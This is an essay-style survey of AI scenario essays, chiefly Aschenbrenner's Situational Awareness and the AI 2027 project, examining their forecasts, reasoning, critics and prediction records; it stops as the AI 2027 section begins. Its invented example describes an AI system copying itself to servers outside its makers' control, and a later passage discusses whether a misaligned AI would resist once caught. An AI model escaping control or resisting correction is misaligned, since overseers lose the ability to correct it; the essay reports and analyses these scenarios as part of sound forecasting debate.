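# AI scenario essays that argue from forecast to policy: Situational Awareness, AI 2027, AI 2040 and their critics

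## What scenario essays are and how they are published

A scenario essay is a long, self-published text that describes a dated sequence of events in the development of advanced artificial intelligence and draws policy conclusions from it, or leads readers to draw them. The form became prominent in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a US government project to build advanced AI. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive within about two years and added that their story was not a recommendation. In July 2026 the same group, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is mainly a recommendation. These essays have found large audiences, and critics object that a vivid story can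 persuade readers more than its evidence justifies.

### The four parts

A full scenario essay contains a dated forecast, a mechanism that carries the forecast forward, a threat narrative and a prescription. A short invented example has all four:

> In March 2029 an AI company finishes a system that programs as well as its best engineers. The company sets 100,000 copies to work on the next system, which takes them three months instead of a year. The one after that takes three weeks. By October none of the staff can follow the research, and the newest system has copied itself to servers outside the company's control. Congress should therefore pass a law before 2029 that requires a licence for the largest training runs.

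The forecast is the claim about March 2029, which readers can check when that date comes. The mechanism is the loop in which each system shortens the work on its successor. The threat narrative, the account of how the development leads to harm, is the escape to outside servers. The prescription is the licence.

These parts depend on one another less than they appear to. A reader may accept the date but doubt the loop, because experiments take time however many programmers there are. Another may believe everything up to October and still oppose the licence because they think it would drive the training runs abroad. The "therefore" depends on at least two further claims, that licensing would slow the work and that the benefits of the delay would outweigh its harms.

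### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Writers define it differently, so a forecast date means little without the definition used. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord collects forecasts for several definitions, including AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs and, more demandingly, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can usefully plan for from below, though once inside they can't say exactly when they entered. He thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI.

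Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that more capable systems do research faster, which yields still more capable systems. In his group's scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

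Whether such a loop can run that fast depends partly on chips, which AI programmers in a data centre cannot make. This explains the interest in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computing power and also finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a more engaging style, attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. He argues that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, so a chip shortage need not stop an intelligence explosion. The argument fails if improving the algorithms soon stops yielding gains on a fixed stock of hardware.

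### How the most likely year can be an unlikely one

The modal year for an event is the most likely year. The median year is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ for AGI because the forecasts are lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but may arrive decades from now or never. The following numbers are invented.

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
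|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 8% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 84% |
| After 2045, or never | 16% | 100% |

The most probable single year is 2027, so it is the mode. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031, which is the median. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at three to one against arrival by the end of it.

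Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, has a distribution of this shape. In the version Forethought published, the most likely year for AI at the level of top experts is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Part of the gap between mode and median comes from events that could delay AGI. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (AI Futures Project, 2025) uses an example with a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each probably won't happen, so a scenario that follows the most likely course leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

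Newspapers have confused the mode with the median. When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its authors' modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with new figures based on medians, though it concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The comparison makes the change in the forecasts look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and measuring from 2027 instead adds a year to the change.

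### "Most likely", "possible" and "should happen"

An author can present a dated story as the most likely course of events, as a possible one, or as one that people should bring about, and each claim needs different support. Trend data and a forecaster's record help show what is likely. To show that something is possible, an author only has to show that no step is out of the question. That can be enough for some policies; in Ord's example, a mayor should prepare for a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting. A claim about what should happen needs an argument about values and about what a policy would do. Low odds don't count against it, since a good plan may be unlikely only because governments have not adopted it. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes *AI 2040* as an analysis of a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence, which is a claim of this third kind.

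Even a scenario described as "most likely" can be improbable as a whole when it contains many details. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the probability of his exact scenario is "extremely small". Lifland told AXRP that the group tried to depict what it thought most likely on the large points, such as misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) and government involvement, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

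The authors also couldn't just write down the most likely event for each month, because the resulting scenario would be calmer than the future is likely to be. Lifland supposes that something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome for each month is then that nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

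Ord complains that many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, when its purpose was to offer an important illustrative scenario. He expects people to write off Kokotajlo and colleagues, and perhaps the wider community around them, when 2027 passes without incident. But they claimed more than Ord suggests, since they called the scenario their best guess and named predictive accuracy as their goal. If an author offers a date as a best guess and then calls it an illustration once the date slips, nothing that happens can count as evidence against the essay. A policy that makes sense only if AGI comes within two years also needs stronger support than an illustration.

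### Publication without a journal

Scenario essays appear on a dedicated website or a blog. *AI 2027* is a well-documented and unusually elaborate case. Five people worked on it for more than half a year, by Kokotajlo's estimate. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games that simulate the development of AGI. More than 100 people commented on a draft in the largest round of feedback, in December 2024. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project counts hundreds of draft readers in all and thanks, among others, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. Lightcone Infrastructure, a separate organisation, built the website, which included research supplements beside the story on topics such as computing power, timelines and the goals of future AI systems.

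Public criticism came after publication, and the authors paid for some of it. They offered $100 for any error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. They also invited bets. Within weeks they had answered several named critics on AI Futures Project's blog, often quoting the objections at length. The contest for rival scenarios was less successful. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people entered and that most of the entries were of very low quality.

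This route is fast, which matters for a forecast. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025 and its first chapter opens in the middle of that year, so a long journal review would have delayed publication until after the dates of its opening predictions. This route can also reach many readers. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, according to the authors.

Scenario essays published this way have no editor with the power to reject them. The authors choose who reads the draft and which comments to act on, and the acknowledgements show who read it, but not whether they agreed with it. Nobody can require the authors to answer criticism or revise the text. When a commenter, Wei Dai, asked why the misaligned AI in the story does not resist once its makers catch it, Kokotajlo called the objection a good one. He said he had thought of it before publication but had decided against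 changing the story because he could see several ways for it to make sense.

The text can also change after publication. In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the foreword of AI 2027, explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were later. They dated the addition, which is good practice but was not required. People who read the essay in its first seven months, when most of the press coverage appeared, did not have that paragraph. Peer reviewers could have insisted on a sentence about the medians near the top and examined the models in the supplements before a million people saw the conclusions, although they could not have checked what will happen in 2027.

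### The ancestor: "What 2026 Looks Like"

Planners used scenarios long before anyone applied them to AGI. Armed forces play out possible wars, and companies such as Shell have tested their strategies against several imagined futures, usually without committing to one. *AI 2027* compares itself to the US military's war games about Taiwan, but its more direct model is a blog post.

On 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year history of the next five years, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It grew out of a workshop where participants wrote short stories about the future of AI, and he later guessed that it took him two months of half-time work. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each later year as if everything before it had happened. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality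 runs forwards. Kokotajlo admitted that he left in some implausible steps because he could think of nothing better.

The post has a dated forecast and a mechanism, but it offers no policy advice. Kokotajlo had also drafted part of 2027, in which AI takes over, but he found it difficult to write, so he posted the rest first and never published that part. In a later note he said that readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had accepted the published years without seeing that such events would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to happen.

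In 2026 the editor Clara Collier went through the predictions with him, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls them "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo claims several hits:

- Language models would write "notes to self" before answering, a technique that researchers now call chain of thought.
- Developers would combine many model calls into what he called bureaucracies, much like today's agent frameworks.
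- AI assistants would become useful in 2026.

He also concedes misses. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, each with its own software, and says he was probably wrong. He remains very unsure how large the effect has been, because bot farm operators do not publish what they know. He overestimated how quickly new factories would relieve the chip shortage. He thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He says he slightly underestimated adoption, since he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and now counts billions.

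An outside grader reached a similar verdict in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly scores add up to 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, and technical predictions were more accurate than social ones. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and revised several after a conversation with Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were too vague to grade firmly. The grader counts the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits, but Collier lists it among the predictions that did not come true.

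The record is good, but it is less clear what it shows. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the forecast a somewhat boring default. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told Sun that dozens of people could have written something as accurate, but that most of them were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. On that view, the post shows the value of following the field closely and writing down the implications, which is a real skill, but it does not show how well anyone can predict what happens after an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo told Collier that the old post should raise confidence in *AI 2027* somewhat, but not without limit, since the newer story covers fewer years but more technological transitions. Jan Kulveit has bet that *AI 2027* will not prove as accurate as its predecessor by April 2028, and stands to lose $800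 if it does and win $100 if it does not.

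## Situational Awareness (2024): from trend lines to a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information. That June he published a series of essays and launched an AGI investment fund.

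In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that if the steady trends in computing power and algorithms hold, AGI will arrive by about 2027. Because AGI can do AI research, he expects superintelligence to follow within a year or a few years. In his view, superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so China will compete for it, most easily by stealing from American laboratories, whose security he considers poor. He concludes that the US government will end up running the project because only a government can provide good enough security.

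*Situational Awareness* runs to 50,000 words over 165 pages, according to Axios (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). It has five numbered chapters, and the third has four parts, on computing clusters, laboratory security, the control of superintelligence and the contest with China. Aschenbrenner meant each essay to stand on its own but recommends reading them together. The policy argument depends on most of the claims that lead to it, since a reader who rejects the military claim, for example, has little reason to want a defence project.

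### Four or five orders of magnitude

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares the four years before OpenAI's GPT-4 with the four years after it. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, these trends increased effective compute by about 1 OOM a year. If both trends continued for four years, a model at the end of 2027 would have 4 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, or 10,000 times as much.

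Aschenbrenner's own best guess is about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times, compared with 4 OOMs from the straight-line trend. The difference matters because he predicts a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he puts at about 4.5 to 6 OOMs (3.5 to 4 from computing power and 1 to 2 from algorithms). The straight-line figure is below that range.

For the next jump, he estimates gains of 2 to 3 OOMs from computing power and 1 to 3 from algorithms. His best guess for algorithms is 2, so a total of 5 requires a third OOM of computing power, from a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls the second OOM "very likely" by the end of 2027 and the third only plausible. The starting date may partly explain this difference. In the chapter on clusters, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he counts from 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, which puts the third OOM in about 2028.

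Small changes in the yearly rate have large effects. The last column below counts from the end of 2023.

| Total growth a year | Gain in four years | Date of a 5-OOM gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 OOMs | 1,000 times | second half of 2030 |
| 1 OOM | 10,000 times | end of 2028 |
| 1.25 OOMs | 100,000 times | end of 2027 |

Aschenbrenner illustrates the top figure by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a laboratory with 100,000 times the effective compute could repeat the training in a little over a minute. It would take 13 minutes with 10,000 times the compute and about two hours with 1,000 times. Any of these would be an enormous change, but only the 100,000-fold increase matches the jump that he says leads to AGI in 2027.

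In an addendum he explains why he expects AGI this decade if it comes soon at all. He now spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) rather than over years, as he used to. Spending on a single cluster can't rise much beyond $1 trillion, and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. So the world may gain over 10 OOMs in the 2020s, after which progress would be much slower. If that isn't enough for AGI, he says, AGI may be "a long way out".

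### From OOMs to ability

Aschenbrenner uses a comparison to children to estimate what a model with 5 more OOMs can do, since the arithmetic alone doesn't show this. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, even if it couldn't handle robots.

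In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) first attacks the comparison between AI models and students. A competent high schooler can learn to drive and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 wrote better than most teenagers but could not multiply long numbers. A single scale from preschooler to PhD hides this unevenness. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed" but relies on it anyway. He could reply that he needs only one job on the scale, AI research, and that unevenness elsewhere doesn't matter. That reply is fair, but he would then need evidence of progress on research work, and most of his evidence about GPT-4 is exam results.

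The two also disagree about data. Laboratories train models on text from the internet, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that they are running out of it. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, has about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit is almost gone after 16 passes. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", but he still expects the laboratories to find a way around the shortage, because people learn a lot from a single textbook by working through problems and models might do the same. He points to AlphaGo, which first imitated human Go players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

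Kannegieter answers that every game of Go ends with a clear winner, but most tasks have no such clear result, so there is no obvious way to tell whether a model's practice went well. Much expertise also exists only in people's heads. His objection is strongest for work that nobody can check quickly and weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

### Why "unhobbling" is so hard to measure

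Effective compute describes the underlying model. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for a further kind of progress, removing obvious limits on how a model can use the ability it already has. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly. Language models worked like that until recently, and they do better when they write out their steps. His examples also include tools such as a web browser, room for longer documents, training on human ratings, and agent software that lets a model plan a task, carry it out and check the result.

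He gives plenty of numbers for these gains, but in different units:

- After training on human ratings, raters liked a small model as much as one over 100 times larger.
- Step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems.
- GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software tasks in a test called SWE-bench, and agent software called Devin raised that to between 14% and 23%.
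- On tasks from the evaluation group METR, the same base model went from 5% to 20% and then to nearly 40% as OpenAI and others improved its training and tools.

These figures for unhobbling don't combine into a trend. A hundredfold gain in how much raters like an answer isn't a hundredfold gain in programming. Two techniques may also fix the same weakness, so multiplying their effects could count the same improvement twice. Aschenbrenner has yearly rates he can extend for computing power and algorithms, but only a list of past successes for unhobbling, which he calls the "hardest to quantify" of his three categories.

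Yet the forecast depends on "unhobbling" more than on anything else. Aschenbrenner expects extra effective compute alone to produce "an incredibly smart ChatGPT". To become something like a remote colleague, the model must also learn the background to a job, as a new employee does in the first month, use a computer as a person would, and think for much longer. He estimates that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which at 100 tokens a minute equals a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would equal months.

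He estimates that last gain using a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking time made up for 1 OOM of training. At that rate, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He qualifies this with "if a similar relationship held", and nothing in the chapter shows that it does. Unlike research, Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner.

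Kannegieter thinks the case for unhobbling assumes what it has to prove. A browser doesn't teach a model which pages to trust, and step-by-step reasoning works only if the model picks the right steps. In 2024 he denied that language models could reason at all, based in part on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of the test (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

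His point about reliability has held up better. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 dependent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner answers that models can learn to notice and correct their errors, perhaps with a little more training. That is possible, but a test of short questions can't show whether models have learned to do this on projects that last several weeks.

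### A decade of research in a year

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, begins with a machine that can do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. By his estimate, these could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He claims that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year.

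Most of the gap between a million and ten is his allowance for the shortage of chips for experiments. He thinks automated researchers would make up for it by testing ideas at small scale, choosing experiments better and avoiding bugs. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that getting experiments right the first time would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

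The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they add little to progress at the leading laboratories. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power, and that millions of automated researchers would get stuck in the same way. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the laboratories' methods. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without being far ahead in algorithms. These points are reasonable, but they are mostly impressions.

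He also has to show that the acceleration would continue as good ideas became harder to find. His rough calculation uses the previous four years, in which algorithms became about 100 times more efficient while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Once software does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers. The next hundredfold gain should need only about ten times as many, so progress would keep speeding up.

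This calculation attributes the discoveries entirely to researchers. On Aschenbrenner's own trend, computing power also grew about 100-fold over those four years, and some of the discoveries must have come from bigger and more frequent experiments. During a one-year intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would hardly change. How much this matters depends on how far researchers' skill can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured for automated researchers because they don't exist yet.

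Aschenbrenner also offers a slower version. In it, AI systems can almost do the work of engineers in 2026 or 2027, and they speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later they automate over 90% of it, and the speed-up passes threefold. The tenfold pace and superintelligence arrive in 2028 or 2029. He presents even this as very fast, and his policy advice would hardly change if the slower version proved right.

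### Weapons, China and a file that spies could steal

The military claim has the least evidence behind it. Aschenbrenner supposes that a superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, invent new weapons of mass destruction or build a missile defence that works. He compares the imbalance to a modern army fighting cavalry armed with bayonets. He credits superior technology and cunning for Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. A new weapon takes time to build and test, however quickly someone designs it, though Aschenbrenner thinks robotics would add a few years' delay at most.

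If Aschenbrenner (2024) is right, even a short lead could decide a war, and he warns that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on laboratory security, he argues that China might build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and might steal what it lacks.

China could steal a model's weights or the algorithmic secrets used to train it. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the finished product without paying for the research or training. Algorithmic secrets are the methods a laboratory uses to train its models. If these methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a two-year lead is worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. Aschenbrenner considers protecting the secrets more urgent, because companies may already be developing the methods that lead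 to AGI. In June 2024 he predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

His evidence of weak security includes Google DeepMind's admission that it is at level 0 of its own security framework, which runs from 0 to 4. A company would need level 3 to resist a state like North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. A finding by RAND, an American policy research institute, supports his view that companies can't fix this alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND as finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

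Aschenbrenner is probably too optimistic about how well a laboratory can protect its secrets. He thinks it can do so because only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works. RAND has since studied that problem separately and finds such insights "far harder to contain" than weights, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### What he predicts and what he recommends

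The fourth chapter, *The Project*, contains the conclusion that made the series famous. Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": the state will step in whether or not anyone likes it. Elsewhere in the chapter he calls the project the only sane option, so he plainly favours it too. Across the series, these are forecasts about what governments and companies will do:

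- Some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028.
- The leading laboratories will merge into it more or less voluntarily.
- Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.
- A few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site.
- Democracies will form a coalition.

And this is advice about what they should do:

- Build the data centres in the United States or close democratic allies. Power them with natural gas or, failing that, deregulate broadly, with exemptions from environmental review and federal control of permits for transmission lines.
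- Tighten security at the laboratories now, first to the standard of secretive trading firms. Prepare with the government for isolated data centres, intense vetting of staff and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.
- Start the government project a couple of years before the intelligence explosion instead of in the middle of it.
- Pool resources with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, on the model of the secret wartime Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons.
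- Offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them offensively. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.
- Enforce a nonproliferation regime if necessary.
- Require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, which he suggests in a footnote.

The coalition appears in both lists because he first predicts it and later treats it as something that leaders must work for.

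Aschenbrenner says that the US government need not nationalise AGI research. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the state. Some readers took the forecast to be stronger than this. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an online digest, says that the government will nationalise the research.

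That flexibility makes the forecast more believable but harder to test. Aschenbrenner is almost certain to be right if a large defence contract counts as "some form of" government project, but he may well be wrong if the project has to involve a merger of the laboratories. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that spending will grow enough to produce AGI and that AGI will matter in war, and disputes only that a state takeover of AI research must follow. The United States already relies on private companies for fighter jets, and could buy AI and impose security rules in much the same way. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that no government has let a private company own a finished nuclear weapon, and he thinks superintelligence belongs in that category. That reply depends on his claim about the military power of superintelligence, which he supports mainly with analogies.

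### What changes if AGI takes longer

Kannegieter cares about the date because he fears what governments might do if they believe it. Leaders who expect a decisive contest within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers and banning some large models. If AGI is ten years further off, there is time to research safety and build trust between countries. He notes that even with such a delay, AGI would arrive earlier than the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers, who gave 2060 as the year by which machines have an even chance of automating work like theirs.

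Aschenbrenner partly agrees, saying that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. His preference for a crash programme over ordinary regulation therefore depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion, the part of the forecast with the least data.

Aschenbrenner's other advice depends on his AGI timeline to different degrees. Better security makes sense on almost any timeline, since secure data centres take years to design and valuable models already exist. Exempting gas plants from environmental review needs a stronger case for haste. Merging competing laboratories needs the strongest case, because a merger would be hard to undo if AGI didn't arrive.

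### Whether the argument feeds the race

The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different charge, that the national-security framing helps create the race it describes. This could hold even if Aschenbrenner is right about the technology. If officials in Washington come to see AGI as a weapon that will decide the next war, officials in Beijing have reason to see it that way too. Each government then treats the other's preparations as proof that its own were justified. Later writers developed a related argument under the name "the Manhattan Trap".

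Aschenbrenner has three possible replies. He expects China to notice AGI anyway, because the models' abilities will be obvious and Chinese spies will be inside the laboratories. He argues that a safe lead makes the race less dangerous, because the United States could stop to solve a safety problem if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. He also wants to reduce the number of competitors by offering to share the benefits.

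One of his own remarks counts against the first reply. In the security chapter he is reassured that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it doesn't yet fully believe in AGI and so isn't spying with full force. If so, it was still possible in 2024 to avoid alerting the leadership, which makes it strange to have called publicly for an American Manhattan Project. The two sides disagree about whether China would have raced without an American programme. He gives reasons to expect that it would, but they are predictions about a government whose plans he could not see.

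The second reply depends on the United States using its lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner says that it may want to, but he also describes the project director's first task as building AGI "fast". *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that a unified national project could reach training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. Epoch had earlier asked whether training runs could reach that size by the end of the decade. The paper also found that just pooling the companies' computers would bring progress forward by about a year. If the project then paused for a year, it would be no further behind than before, but if it kept going, it would have less time for safety work.

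### The record by October 2026

Many of Aschenbrenner's dated claims still have time to run. The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Claim | His date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion a year | about 2026 | Ahead of forecast; Goldman Sachs' model gives $765 billion |
| Training compute grows about 0.5 OOMs a year | through the decade | About on trend; Epoch AI's baseline is slightly faster |
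| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | "next generation or two" | Correct |
| Electricity limits the largest clusters | 2026 and after | Largely correct |
| Laboratories leak key breakthroughs to China | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Public evidence can't settle it |
| AGI | end of 2027 | Open |
| Government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open; the laboratories are still separate companies |
| Superintelligence | by 2030 | Open |

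Investment is Aschenbrenner's most clearly successful forecast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital goods in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Goldman Sachs, starting from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, projects $765 billion in AI spending alone in 2026, about 50% more than Aschenbrenner expected. This spending shows that companies expect large returns, but not that they will get them. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match their investment.

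Epoch AI's earlier study examined compute growth of fourfold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is slightly above Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, while people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that grades his predictions, gives scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as of May 2026. These scores confirm his forecast that models would soon beat PhDs on test problems. His forecast for 2027 is about automating a research job, which is much harder to check with exam questions.

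Aschenbrenner's record on electricity is more mixed than the table suggests. The same blog post credits him with seeing, about six months before the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, that power would limit AI more than chips would. But he was too hopeful about how quickly companies could build efficient gas plants. He had thought it would take about two years, while the post mentions waits of up to six years for the largest gas turbines. His advice to build quickly with natural gas depends on the shorter timeline.

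The prediction about government involvement is the hardest to score. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* still described the lack of state involvement in AI as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons and space exploration. But Aschenbrenner had predicted only that around 2026 or 2027 Washington would begin asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and an official body proposed one much sooner than that.

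### Influence and the investment fund

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Situational Awareness* had used the same historical model five months earlier, but the evidence doesn't establish that the Commission took the idea from Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) lists the Commission's report, a post by Ivanka Trump and Aschenbrenner's series together in its notes. This shows that people writing about a national project saw the three as related, but not how the Commission reached its view. The Manhattan Project is also the obvious comparison for anyone who wants a large, urgent American research programme, so the Commission could have chosen it independently.

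If someone traced the Commission's recommendation to Aschenbrenner, it would complicate his record, because he would have helped bring about what he predicted. The recommendation would then not be independent evidence that states turn to such projects of their own accord. The link would also support the charge in *Against Aschenbrenner*.

Other signs of influence are easier to document, though they show only that serious people read and discussed the series, not how many agreed with it. Axios published ten takeaways from the series within three weeks and called it a "useful, eye-opening synthesis" of conversations in Silicon Valley, while warning that it relied on a lot of speculation. In September 2024 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at a Stanford Digital Economy Lab event titled *Situational Awareness*. Epoch AI compared its estimates for a national project with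 Aschenbrenner's.

Aschenbrenner also stood to gain if readers believed him. He was raising money for his fund when the series came out, which Kannegieter lists among the reasons to examine its claims closely. At the end of the chapter on clusters, Aschenbrenner hints that shares in Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC are "still not even close to fully priced in". Investors who hold such shares can profit when others come to expect AGI, even if it never arrives.

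The fund is also evidence that he meant what he wrote, since he would lose money on it if AI spending collapsed. It gives no reason to doubt the published trends, which readers can check against Epoch AI's data. The fund matters more where he relied on his own judgement, as in adding the fifth OOM or deciding how far unhobbling would go. In both cases he chose the assumption that brings AGI sooner.

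## AI 2027 (2025): the story, its two endings and how readers took it

*AI 2027* has much in common with *Situational Awareness*, including automated research, stolen weights and a contest with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China will get superintelligence first, while Kokotajlo and colleagues worry more that whoever gets it first will lose control of it. Their story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and splits into two endings in autumn 2027.

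### From clumsy assistants to automated research

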